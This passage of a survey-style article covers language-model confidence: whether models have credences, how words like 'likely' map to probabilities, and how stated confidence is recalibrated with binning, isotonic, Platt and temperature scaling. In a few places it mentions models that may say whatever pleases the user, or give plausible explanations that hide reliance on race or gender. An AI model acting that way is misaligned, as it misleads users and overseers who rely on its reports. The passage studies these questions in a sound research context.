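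The models did worse when the costs were described in an unfamiliar way, for example as a trading contract after training on insurance and medical-style interventions. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions. On the same test, three of the models trained to show their reasoning did worse than they had before training, when they had only been told to reason step by step.

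## Do language models have credences?

If a language model gives rain a 70% chance and bets accordingly, it is natural to say that it has a credence of 0.7 in rain. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who say this generally mean it literally. By a credence they mean the same kind of mental state that people have, which combines with desires to cause behaviour. Making choices that fit a probability function, as in Savage's theorem, is not enough to have one. They think it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and warn that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

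### Measuring a credence or engineering a number

Researchers who describe a model's confidence could mean its token probabilities. Keeling and Street reply that researchers attribute confidence in claims like "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", and not only in claims about which word comes next. They could also mean a number that developers have engineered to be useful. A developer who wants to warn users about unreliable answers needs numbers that match the model's accuracy, however the model produces them. But many researchers also want models to be honest about their internal states, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model's confidence is different from the number it reports.

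Suppose developers train a model to add a percentage to every answer, and reward it only for calibration. The model gets 90% of questions about capital cities right and 40% of questions about minor novelists, so it learns to attach 90% to every answer about capitals and 40% to every answer about novelists. On questions like these its reports are perfectly calibrated, and they help users decide which topics to check. But if it were asked for the capital of Australia, it would attach 90% to either "Sydney" or "Canberra", so the number reflects its record on the topic rather than its confidence in the answer.

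Another model might be equally well calibrated because it reports an estimate that it also uses when deciding whether to check a source or accept a bet. Researchers can't distinguish these two models by measuring calibration. They would have to test whether the state that produces the number also affects the model's other behaviour.

### Evidence and measurement

Keeling and Street don't treat models' own reports of confidence as evidence that models have credences, because a system trained to imitate human language might produce such reports without having credences. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do, such as moving through a simulated place by text commands and then describing its layout. However, a model might instead do this using statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but this shows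 only that the activations carry information about truth. The state that carries this information need not be a belief, and a belief-like state could be all-or-nothing rather than a matter of degree.

Later experiments make it more plausible that models have a graded state. Steering Gemma's activations raised and lowered its stated confidence, and Smolin and Wilder could use one number per case to predict much of what capable models reported and decided. Neither result shows that the state does everything a human credence does.

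Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because a model picks its words partly at random, so any single report depends partly on chance. Repeating the question reduces this problem, but the frequencies of the answers depend on settings that the user chooses. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2, although the model is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and letting the model pick from all possible tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of "Yes" should reveal a credence.

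### Defining credence by "yes" and "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to define a model's credence in a claim p by its token probabilities. These are probabilities of words rather than of whole claims, so they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and build the definition in stages. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.13, all ways of disagreeing 0.07, and everything else 0.30.

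1. The simplest proposal is that the credence is the probability of "Yes", or 0.50. This is too low, because the model could also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed".
2. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing gives as(p) = 0.63. This is still too low, because the model might avoid the question altogether.
3. Adding up the ways of disagreeing gives ds(p) = 0.07. The credence is then the share of agreement among the answers that either agree or disagree:

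cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)] = 0.63/0.70 = 0.90.

The calculation resembles P(True), but Hofweber and colleagues offer it as an account of what a model's credence is. The account allows credences in p and not-p that don't sum to 1, so it can describe an incoherent model. But it assumes that the model's answers reveal its beliefs, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

Keeling and Street considered the same formula but rejected it because they saw no good reason to count "yes" and "no" while ignoring "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to p. Under the formula, a model that says "I'm not sure" 90% of the time, "yes" 9% of the time and "no" 1% of the time has a credence of 0.90, the same as a model that says "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time.

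Hofweber and colleagues leave out such phrases so that they can test whether a model's hedges match its credence, which requires defining the credence independently of the hedges. This is a good reason for separating the two, but it doesn't make 0.90 a believable credence for a model whose answers nearly always express uncertainty. Keeling and Street also note that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one wording.

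### Truth and coherence

The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues deny that every model has beliefs. A false belief is defective, but you can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so an internal state that helps it predict a popular falsehood serves its function. They argue that such a state isn't a belief, even if it represents the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the function of the model's states, and so turn them into beliefs. They acknowledge the possible objection that human raters reward what they think is true, which may not be closely enough connected to what is true.

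In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject the related argument that a system built to predict words can't have beliefs. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A text predictor could also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they require truth to be the standard by which the state is judged, not merely useful to the model.

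Hofweber and colleagues use the same distinction to decide which models ought to be coherent. Norms of rationality apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but they don't apply to a toaster. A pretrained model learns from texts that contradict one another, so if it gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, it may have learned those texts well. The same credences are a fault in a model trained for truthfulness. Jim Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to models trained for truthfulness as they do to people. It is hard to test whether these models obey the norms, because their incoherence could be a failure of rationality or a faithful reflection of their pretraining.

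The training that is supposed to give a model beliefs may also make the formula for measuring them unreliable. A model rewarded for correct guesses should say "yes" to any claim that is more likely than not, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. The formula would then assign a credence of 1 to a claim for which 0.6 would be reasonable.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. They think that bets and scoring rules won't reveal a model's credences, because a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Developers can use a scoring rule as a reward in training, but this changes the model as well as its reports. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

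- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about claims on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of the same claims.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to output.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes met the accuracy requirement on the original sentences but failed the coherence requirement. Coherence isn't enough either, because a signal that tracks what is true in some imaginary world could be coherent without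 being what the model believes.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by steering, which means altering the model's activations. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers steer it so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the altered state as a belief. Gemma's stored confidence meets part of this requirement, but steering alone can't show that the confidence is coherent or uniform. Marks and Tegmark found weak evidence against uniformity in other models, where the direction that represented truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

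### Behaviour, internal states and quasi-beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether belief requires a particular internal state. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require an internal state that represents what the system believes and plays the right causal role. If two models always behaved alike but only one had such a state, an interpretationist would attribute beliefs to both and a representationalist to only one.

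Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find some support on both views for the claim that language models have beliefs. Coding agents make plans, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail, which is easy to explain by beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the task. For representationalists, they cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But they regard the question as open, mainly because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One reply is that each session creates a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs but says whatever pleases the user. This second reply is hard to test by behaviour alone, because almost any inconsistency can be explained as lying.

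Some sceptics hold that models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. The Othello result counts against this, because the model built a representation of a board that nobody had described to it. Shanahan (2024) defends a milder scepticism in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He argues that belief is closely connected to behaviour, and that a bare model of word sequences does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as these systems become more sophisticated.

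Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets the dispute aside with the term "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour lets us interpret it as believing the claim, whether or not it really does. A quasi-credence of 0.7 could be defined in the same way, and the hidden numbers that Smolin and Wilder inferred would be good candidates. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to learn about its user. Chalmers's term lets researchers discuss how a model behaves without first agreeing on a theory of belief, but it doesn't explain how a modern model differs from ELIZA.

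### What would hold the credence?

Many people can use one model at the same time, so if there are credences, we need to know what has them. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation over the trained model or a particular computer. The trained model doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and each machine handles many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real even though no single machine contains it.

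The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript connects one step to the next. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that the model also carries forward information from its earlier processing. When Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", a feature for that word was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. If the service switched to a different model halfway through the line, the new model would receive the words so far but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation handled by two models probably involves two minds, whereas Chalmers's thread would continue through the switch.

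Another candidate is the character that the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the direction that represents truth in a model's activations depends on which character it is playing. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue on interpretationist grounds that the character has the beliefs. When a person plays a queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the player's beliefs and desires explain what the queen does, so we don't need to attribute a mind to the queen. Keeling and Street doubt that a language model has a unified psychology of its own that could explain what its character does in the same way. They also argue that the character isn't just a projection by the user, like the volleyball that a castaway befriends in *Cast Away*, because a user's predictions about it can turn out to be wrong when it replies.

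The choice between these candidates affects what counts as incoherence. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance in one conversation and a dry day a 40% chance in another. If the trained model holds both credences, it is incoherent. If each conversation has its own credences, this is only a disagreement, like the one between Maria and her friend about the rain. On this second view, most of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found in GPT-OSS-120B is disagreement between conversations, although it could still harm a user who relies on several of them.

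### What depends on the answer

A user deciding whether to trust a model's stated 80% confidence needs evidence of how often such answers are right on similar questions. A hospital could check this from its records without deciding whether the model has credences, or whether they belong to the model or to a character it plays. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reliable measures of uncertainty can sometimes justify trust without examining the system's internals.

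A model's internal states matter more when we want to know whether it is honest. If a model interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations, its explanations may sound reasonable even if it relied on race or gender. To detect this, researchers need to find the states that guided the recommendation and compare them with the explanation. They could do this without agreeing on whether those states are beliefs in the full sense.

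Questions about welfare and responsibility are harder to separate from the philosophical dispute. On some theories, harming someone means frustrating their desires, so it matters whether a model really has desires or only quasi-desires. It also matters what has the desires, because ending a conversation might end the existence of one candidate but not affect another.

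## Can words such as "likely" be translated into numbers?

People and language models often express confidence in words, so anyone acting on a word such as "likely" has to decide what probability it means. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a case in which even the writers disagreed about the probability they meant. In March 1951, the CIA board that drafted American intelligence estimates, on which Kent sat, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent gave his own figure of 65%, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

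### Fixing the meaning

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this by giving each phrase a number. They began with 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence behind an estimate could rarely support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
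| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for claims whose odds nobody could estimate, which ruled out "serious possibility". The scheme had gaps; for example, no phrase covered a 15% chance. It was also slightly inconsistent, because Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" but told readers that "unlikely" meant a chance of about 25%. Some colleagues objected that he was giving language false precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

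Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He considered a term to have an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts putting it between 60% and 80%. "Possibly" and "serious possibility" did not, and the analysts' answers for "serious possibility" clustered around two separate values. The policy officers, who read such estimates, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts, who wrote them.

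The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also uses a fixed scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. Some saw only the words, others could also consult the scale, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no range in the text | Median estimate, range in the text |
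|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without ranges in the text, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding ranges reduced the share of estimates that contradicted the scale, from 53% to 41%. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the trouble with the negative phrases. The researchers had rewritten four sentences, and one now said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who missed the double negative would have given a high number for a low probability.

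Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the scale that American intelligence agencies use. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for readers who saw only the words, 39% for those who could click through to the scale (fewer than half did), and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after the phrase. Readers can therefore follow a fixed scale fairly well when they see the numbers, though the numbers then make the words largely unnecessary.

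### A point, a range or a distribution

The simplest translation gives each phrase one number. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists medians from a survey, including 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". A range allows for some vagueness. For example, the American intelligence scale defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. A distribution also records how often speakers mean each number.

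A membership function is similar, but it describes how well each number fits the phrase, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Wintle and colleagues built one from each person's lowest, best and highest estimates. If someone answers 55%, 70% and 85% for "likely", the function rises in a straight line from 0 at 55 to 1 at 70, then falls back to 0 at 85. For x between 55 and 70,

μ(x) = (x − 55)/(70 − 55),

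so 60% fits the word to degree 1/3. These degrees aren't shares of speakers and need not sum to 1. To calculate an average from them, we would also have to assume how often speakers have each credence when they choose the word.

The choice between these representations can change a decision. Suppose the organisers of a village fete can hire a tent for £200, and the tent will save them £300 if it rains. They should hire it if the probability of rain is above 2/3. The forecaster says rain is "likely". When past forecasters said this, they meant a probability of 0.5 in 40% of cases, 0.7 in 50% and 0.8 in 10%.

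| How the organisers translate "likely" | Probability of rain | Expected saving | Hire the tent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point: the median | 0.7 | £210 | Yes |
| Range | 0.5 to 0.8 | £150 to £240 | Unclear |
| Distribution: the mean | 0.63 | £189 | No |

The mean is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.63. It is below the median, 0.7, because forecasters who intend a different number usually intend a lower one.

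The choice of translation also affects whether we call a forecaster calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says rain is "likely" on 100 days, and it rains on 63 of them. If we translate "likely" as 0.7, the forecaster is overconfident by seven percentage points. If we use the range, the forecaster is not overconfident, because 0.63 falls within it. If we use the mean of the distribution, which is 0.63, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), by Peiqi Wang and colleagues, treats each phrase as a distribution and adapts the measures of calibration accordingly.

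If "likely" stands for a range, it is unclear where that range ends. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, asked people to judge sentences about what a player searching a maze for keys believed. The thresholds that best fitted their judgements were 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "certain". By these thresholds, a claim with a credence of 0.99 is still "likely". But a speaker who was almost certain would normally say so, which gives listeners a reason to infer a lower number from "likely". The IPCC intends "likely" to cover 66% to 100%, but Wintle and colleagues point out that this is not the intuitive reading, since "very likely" starts at 90%.

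### Models as readers

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested ten models and 94 people on 14 phrases. A typical question asked how likely Maria thought it was that her boss had two pets, given that she believed it was "likely". Each answer's score was the percentage of people's answers that matched it. GPT-4 averaged 24.4 and individual people averaged 17.6. Always giving the most popular answer would have scored 27.6. Seven of the ten models outscored the average person. A model can do this by giving a typical answer every time, and the models' answers did vary less than people's. The scores show that these models had learned what the phrases usually mean, which may differ from what a particular speaker means.

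The models did worse when they had their own information about the claim. The researchers replaced the claims about Maria's boss with true and false claims from general knowledge, such as what the capital of Peru is. "Likely" should get the same number whether the claim is true or false, because the question is about the speaker's belief. But the six best models gave numbers that were on average 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones, and for "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

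Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found less agreement between models and people. They compared the models' answers for 17 phrases with those from an earlier survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 points.

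Those models are now old. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 words without any surrounding sentence. They compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. Overall, the models put the words in the same order as people did. Their numbers were nearly identical to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher for most of the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people, who have long disagreed about that word.

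Translating word by word can also make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. If rain is "likely", a dry day is "unlikely", so the numbers for the two words should sum to 100%. In Petridis and colleagues' results, they sum to about 96% for the models and 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model used its own vocabulary consistently. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word or phrase, then gave it that phrase in a separate prompt and asked for a number. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than the 25 points a model would average by always answering 50. The strongest models therefore translate between numbers and isolated words fairly consistently. The experiment didn't include claims that a model might believe or reject, so it doesn't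 show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with their own.

### Models as writers

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable phrase for a probability implied by data. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked the model to complete a sentence about whether the next would be below 99. The options ranged from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". GPT-4 beat chance on all four measures of consistency but scored well below perfect on most. Asking it to reason step by step clearly improved only one of the four scores.

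When a model hedges its own answer, there is usually no such table of data, so researchers compare the hedge with other signs of the model's uncertainty. Belem and colleagues report that Yona and colleagues (2024) found only low correlations between the two. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar method:

1. A second model splits a response into separate claims and rates how decisively the response states each one.
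2. The researchers measure the first model's confidence in each claim by agreement among repeated answers.
3. The researchers compare the decisiveness of each claim with the model's confidence in it.

The paper then trains models to hedge in line with their own confidence, using phrases matched to numbers from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. A hedge that faithfully reflects the model's confidence can still mislead, because the matching word for a misconception the model always repeats would be "certainly".

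Hedges can nevertheless be more informative than numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compared three signals across 80 models: token probabilities, stated numbers, and scores that another model gave to the wording of each answer. The wording scores were the best calibrated and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. This may be partly because the scoring model can detect some false answers and may give the same "probably" a lower score in those cases, as the models in Belem and colleagues' experiment did.

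### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

A dictionary also covers only the hedge, not the rest of the answer. Band and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard, linguistic calibration, that judges a text by the forecasts people make after reading it. Calibration has its usual meaning but applies to the readers' probabilities instead of the writer's. Suppose a model writes "likely" in answers to many medical questions and is right 60% of the time. If readers give these answers a probability of 0.75, the texts are miscalibrated, even if the model's own estimate was 0.6. The model could correct this by using a weaker phrase or explaining what could make the answer wrong.

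The result depends on who the readers are. Suppose 60% of the claims described as "likely" are true, and half the readers take the word to mean 0.4 while the other half take it to mean 0.8. Their average forecast is 0.6, which matches the frequency, but neither group is calibrated. Each reader's expected squared penalty is 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28, compared with 0.24 for a reader who forecasts 0.6. Using a language model instead of recruiting readers could save researchers money, but the model would be a poor substitute if its own opinion of a claim affected how it interpreted a hedge.

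Research on users shows why it matters to test the whole text. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between how confident a model is and how confident people think it is. According to Petridis and colleagues, the study found that users systematically overestimated the accuracy of the model's answers, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence without improving accuracy. A dictionary of hedges would not capture this effect of length. Petridis and colleagues also expect readers to underestimate the probability a model is expressing if it uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than people do. Both errors can occur in one answer, since a long explanation may persuade a patient that a model is reliable while its use of "unlikely" leads the patient to underestimate the risk of a side effect.

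Words can also convey more than probability. According to Youboox's *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), researchers at the University of Essex surveyed more than 4,000 UK residents and found that some of the IPCC's phrases made people think scientists were divided.

### One dictionary or many?

Institutions translate these words into different numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three official definitions of "likely": 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO. On the American intelligence scale, "likely" includes 58%, which is below all three of these ranges. Of the four definitions, only the IPCC's includes 95%.

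How readers interpret a word such as "likely" also depends on the topic. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about extreme temperatures than in one about sea levels in the distant past. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that the severity of an outcome affects how people interpret the same phrase. The IPCC's numbers also do not all measure the same thing. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the panel calculates some of them with Bayesian statistics, which can give the probability of a hypothesis, and others with frequentist statistics, which do not. A reader who correctly translates "very likely" as over 90% may therefore not have learned anyone's credence.

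Some patterns hold across languages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a survey by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries and 17 languages, in which people generally took phrases for high probabilities to mean lower numbers than the IPCC intended, and phrases for low probabilities to mean higher ones. But particular phrases may not translate well. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5's by 65, possibly because a common Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", and suspecting that a claim is true means thinking it probably is.

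Translating a single speaker's words is more promising. Budescu and colleagues found that each reader's numbers were fairly stable from sentence to sentence, even though readers differed widely from one another. The strongest models in Petridis and colleagues' tests were also self-consistent. Anyone who has a model's past answers can count how often it was right when it said "likely", just as they could when it said "70%". This gives the word a number but doesn't establish what the model meant by it. The number also may not hold for a new topic or for the model's next version.

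## Can stated confidence be converted into calibrated probabilities?

Anyone with a record of a model's past answers can correct its stated confidence. If 80% of the answers it gave at "95%" were right, we can read its next "95%" as 80%. This takes little work and can be done for any model, but two answers with the same stated confidence still get the same corrected probability. Developers can also train the model to state more accurate probabilities, which can teach it to distinguish between such answers, though training doesn't always succeed.

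### What a correction can fix

A recalibration map g replaces each stated confidence c with the observed accuracy of answers given at c:

g(c) = Pr(the answer is right | the model states c).

*Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that we should estimate the calibration map on questions outside the training data, because a model's outputs follow a different pattern on questions it was trained on.

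Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only two numbers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The average squared error is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825 for the answers at 95%, and 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34 for those at 80%. The Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1825 + 0.1 × 0.34 ≈ 0.198. The corrected numbers reduce it to 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.169.

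Most of that improvement comes from getting the average level right, which takes no information about individual answers. Since 770 of the 1,000 answers are right, someone who ignored the model's reports and always said 77% would score 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. This accounts for about 0.021 of the 0.029 improvement. The remaining 0.008 comes from the difference between the two groups, which was already present in the model's reports. The correction adds no discrimination, since 180 of the 230 wrong answers are still in the group with the higher number and AUROC is 0.58 before and after.

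### Drawing the map

Real models use more than two confidence levels, and some levels occur too rarely for a simple count to be reliable. The usual methods therefore pool data from similar levels.

Binning divides the confidence scale into ranges, such as 80% to 90%, and replaces each stated confidence in a range with the share of answers in that range that were right. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that this can change how answers rank by confidence. If 70% of the answers given with 80% to 90% confidence are right, but only 60% of those given with 90% to 100% confidence are, the answers with higher stated confidence get the lower probability.

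Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never falls as stated confidence rises. If the two ranges contain equally many answers, it merges them and gives both 65%. This prevents reversals, but it also gives the same probability to answers that previously had different ones.

Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

g(c) = σ(a ln[c/(1 − c)] + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

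The formula converts the stated confidence to log odds, multiplies them by a, adds b, and converts the result back to a probability. In the example above, a = 0.89 and b = −1.23 turn 95% into 80% and 80% into 50%. If a is positive, the answers keep the same ranking by confidence.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, leaves out b and divides the log odds by a number T, the temperature. It can move a report towards 50% but never past it. The temperature that turns 95% into 80% turns 80% into 66%, but a report of 80% should become 50%.

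The choice between temperature scaling and Platt scaling matters for weak models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on science questions and on questions about common misconceptions, fitting each recalibration map on 200 answers. Google's Gemma 3 1B got about a quarter of the science questions right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.030. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262 and could hardly do better, because it couldn't bring the model's confidence below 50%.

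Isotonic regression often did as well on ECE, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, and in the worst cases into one, which is the same as always stating the average. Binning can worsen calibration even on familiar questions. When Zhao and colleagues fitted four kinds of map to Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence, binning raised its ECE on one general-knowledge test from 0.176 to 0.232, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.026. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which represents the confidence in a response as a distribution, also found Platt scaling the most consistent of these four methods.

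Corrected confidences can have a low ECE and still not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of Shen's science questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.051, but its AUROC was 0.509. Its corrected confidences were about right on average but almost useless for finding the wrong answers. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a user could accept answers without checking them, with 95% assurance that no more than 20% would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold.

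### New topics, new prompts and new evidence

A map is fitted to a model's reports and accuracy on particular questions, and the relation between the two can differ on other questions. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the misconceptions. A report of 95% would stay at about 95% under the first setting and drop to 58% under the second.

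In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 models judge other models' answers to eight kinds of task, including school maths, summaries and computer code, and state the probability that each answer was correct. A Platt map fitted on one kind of task made the probabilities worse on another in 34% of cases. A temperature fitted on 16 marked answers from the new task made them worse in 9% of cases. Each test used only 24 answers, so the overall rates are more reliable than any single comparison.

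Afrin and Shihab found that the size of the change in accuracy between the old and new tasks was a poor predictor of which maps would fail. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the model's average corrected confidence also falls to 60%, the map may still work well. If that average stays at 80%, the map must be wrong by at least 20 points on average. Measuring the fall in accuracy also requires marked answers, which could be used to fit a new map.

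Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some assumption about how a new task resembles the old one, no method can guarantee calibration on the new task using only answers that have not been marked right or wrong. For example, a model that states 90% for nearly every answer about tax law could be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and its stated confidence would be the same in either case.

A map can also fail on the same questions if the model receives more information. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) fitted an isotonic map to the confidence that models stated before looking anything up. After several rounds of retrieval, a Mistral model stated an average confidence of 93% for the answers in its top confidence range, and 79% of them were right. The old map lowered the average to 56%, which was further from the model's actual accuracy than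 the original reports. Changing the prompt causes a similar problem for token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a map fitted under one prompt and applied to the same answers under another gave a Brier score 0.05 to 0.15 worse than a map fitted under the second prompt.

Fitting a new map doesn't take much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 marked answers were enough to improve calibration substantially on maths questions. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a fast way to estimate the uncertainty of models that only expose their text, reduced ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 0.271 to 0.050 with about 100 marked answers. The method's estimates were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on those subjects than on familiar ones, and the new map didn't improve this.

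### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Training isn't bound by this limit, because it can change which answers get which numbers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show that a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic in fairly predictable ways. Lin and colleagues divided addition and subtraction problems into types, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and trained it to state that accuracy after each answer to a problem of that type.

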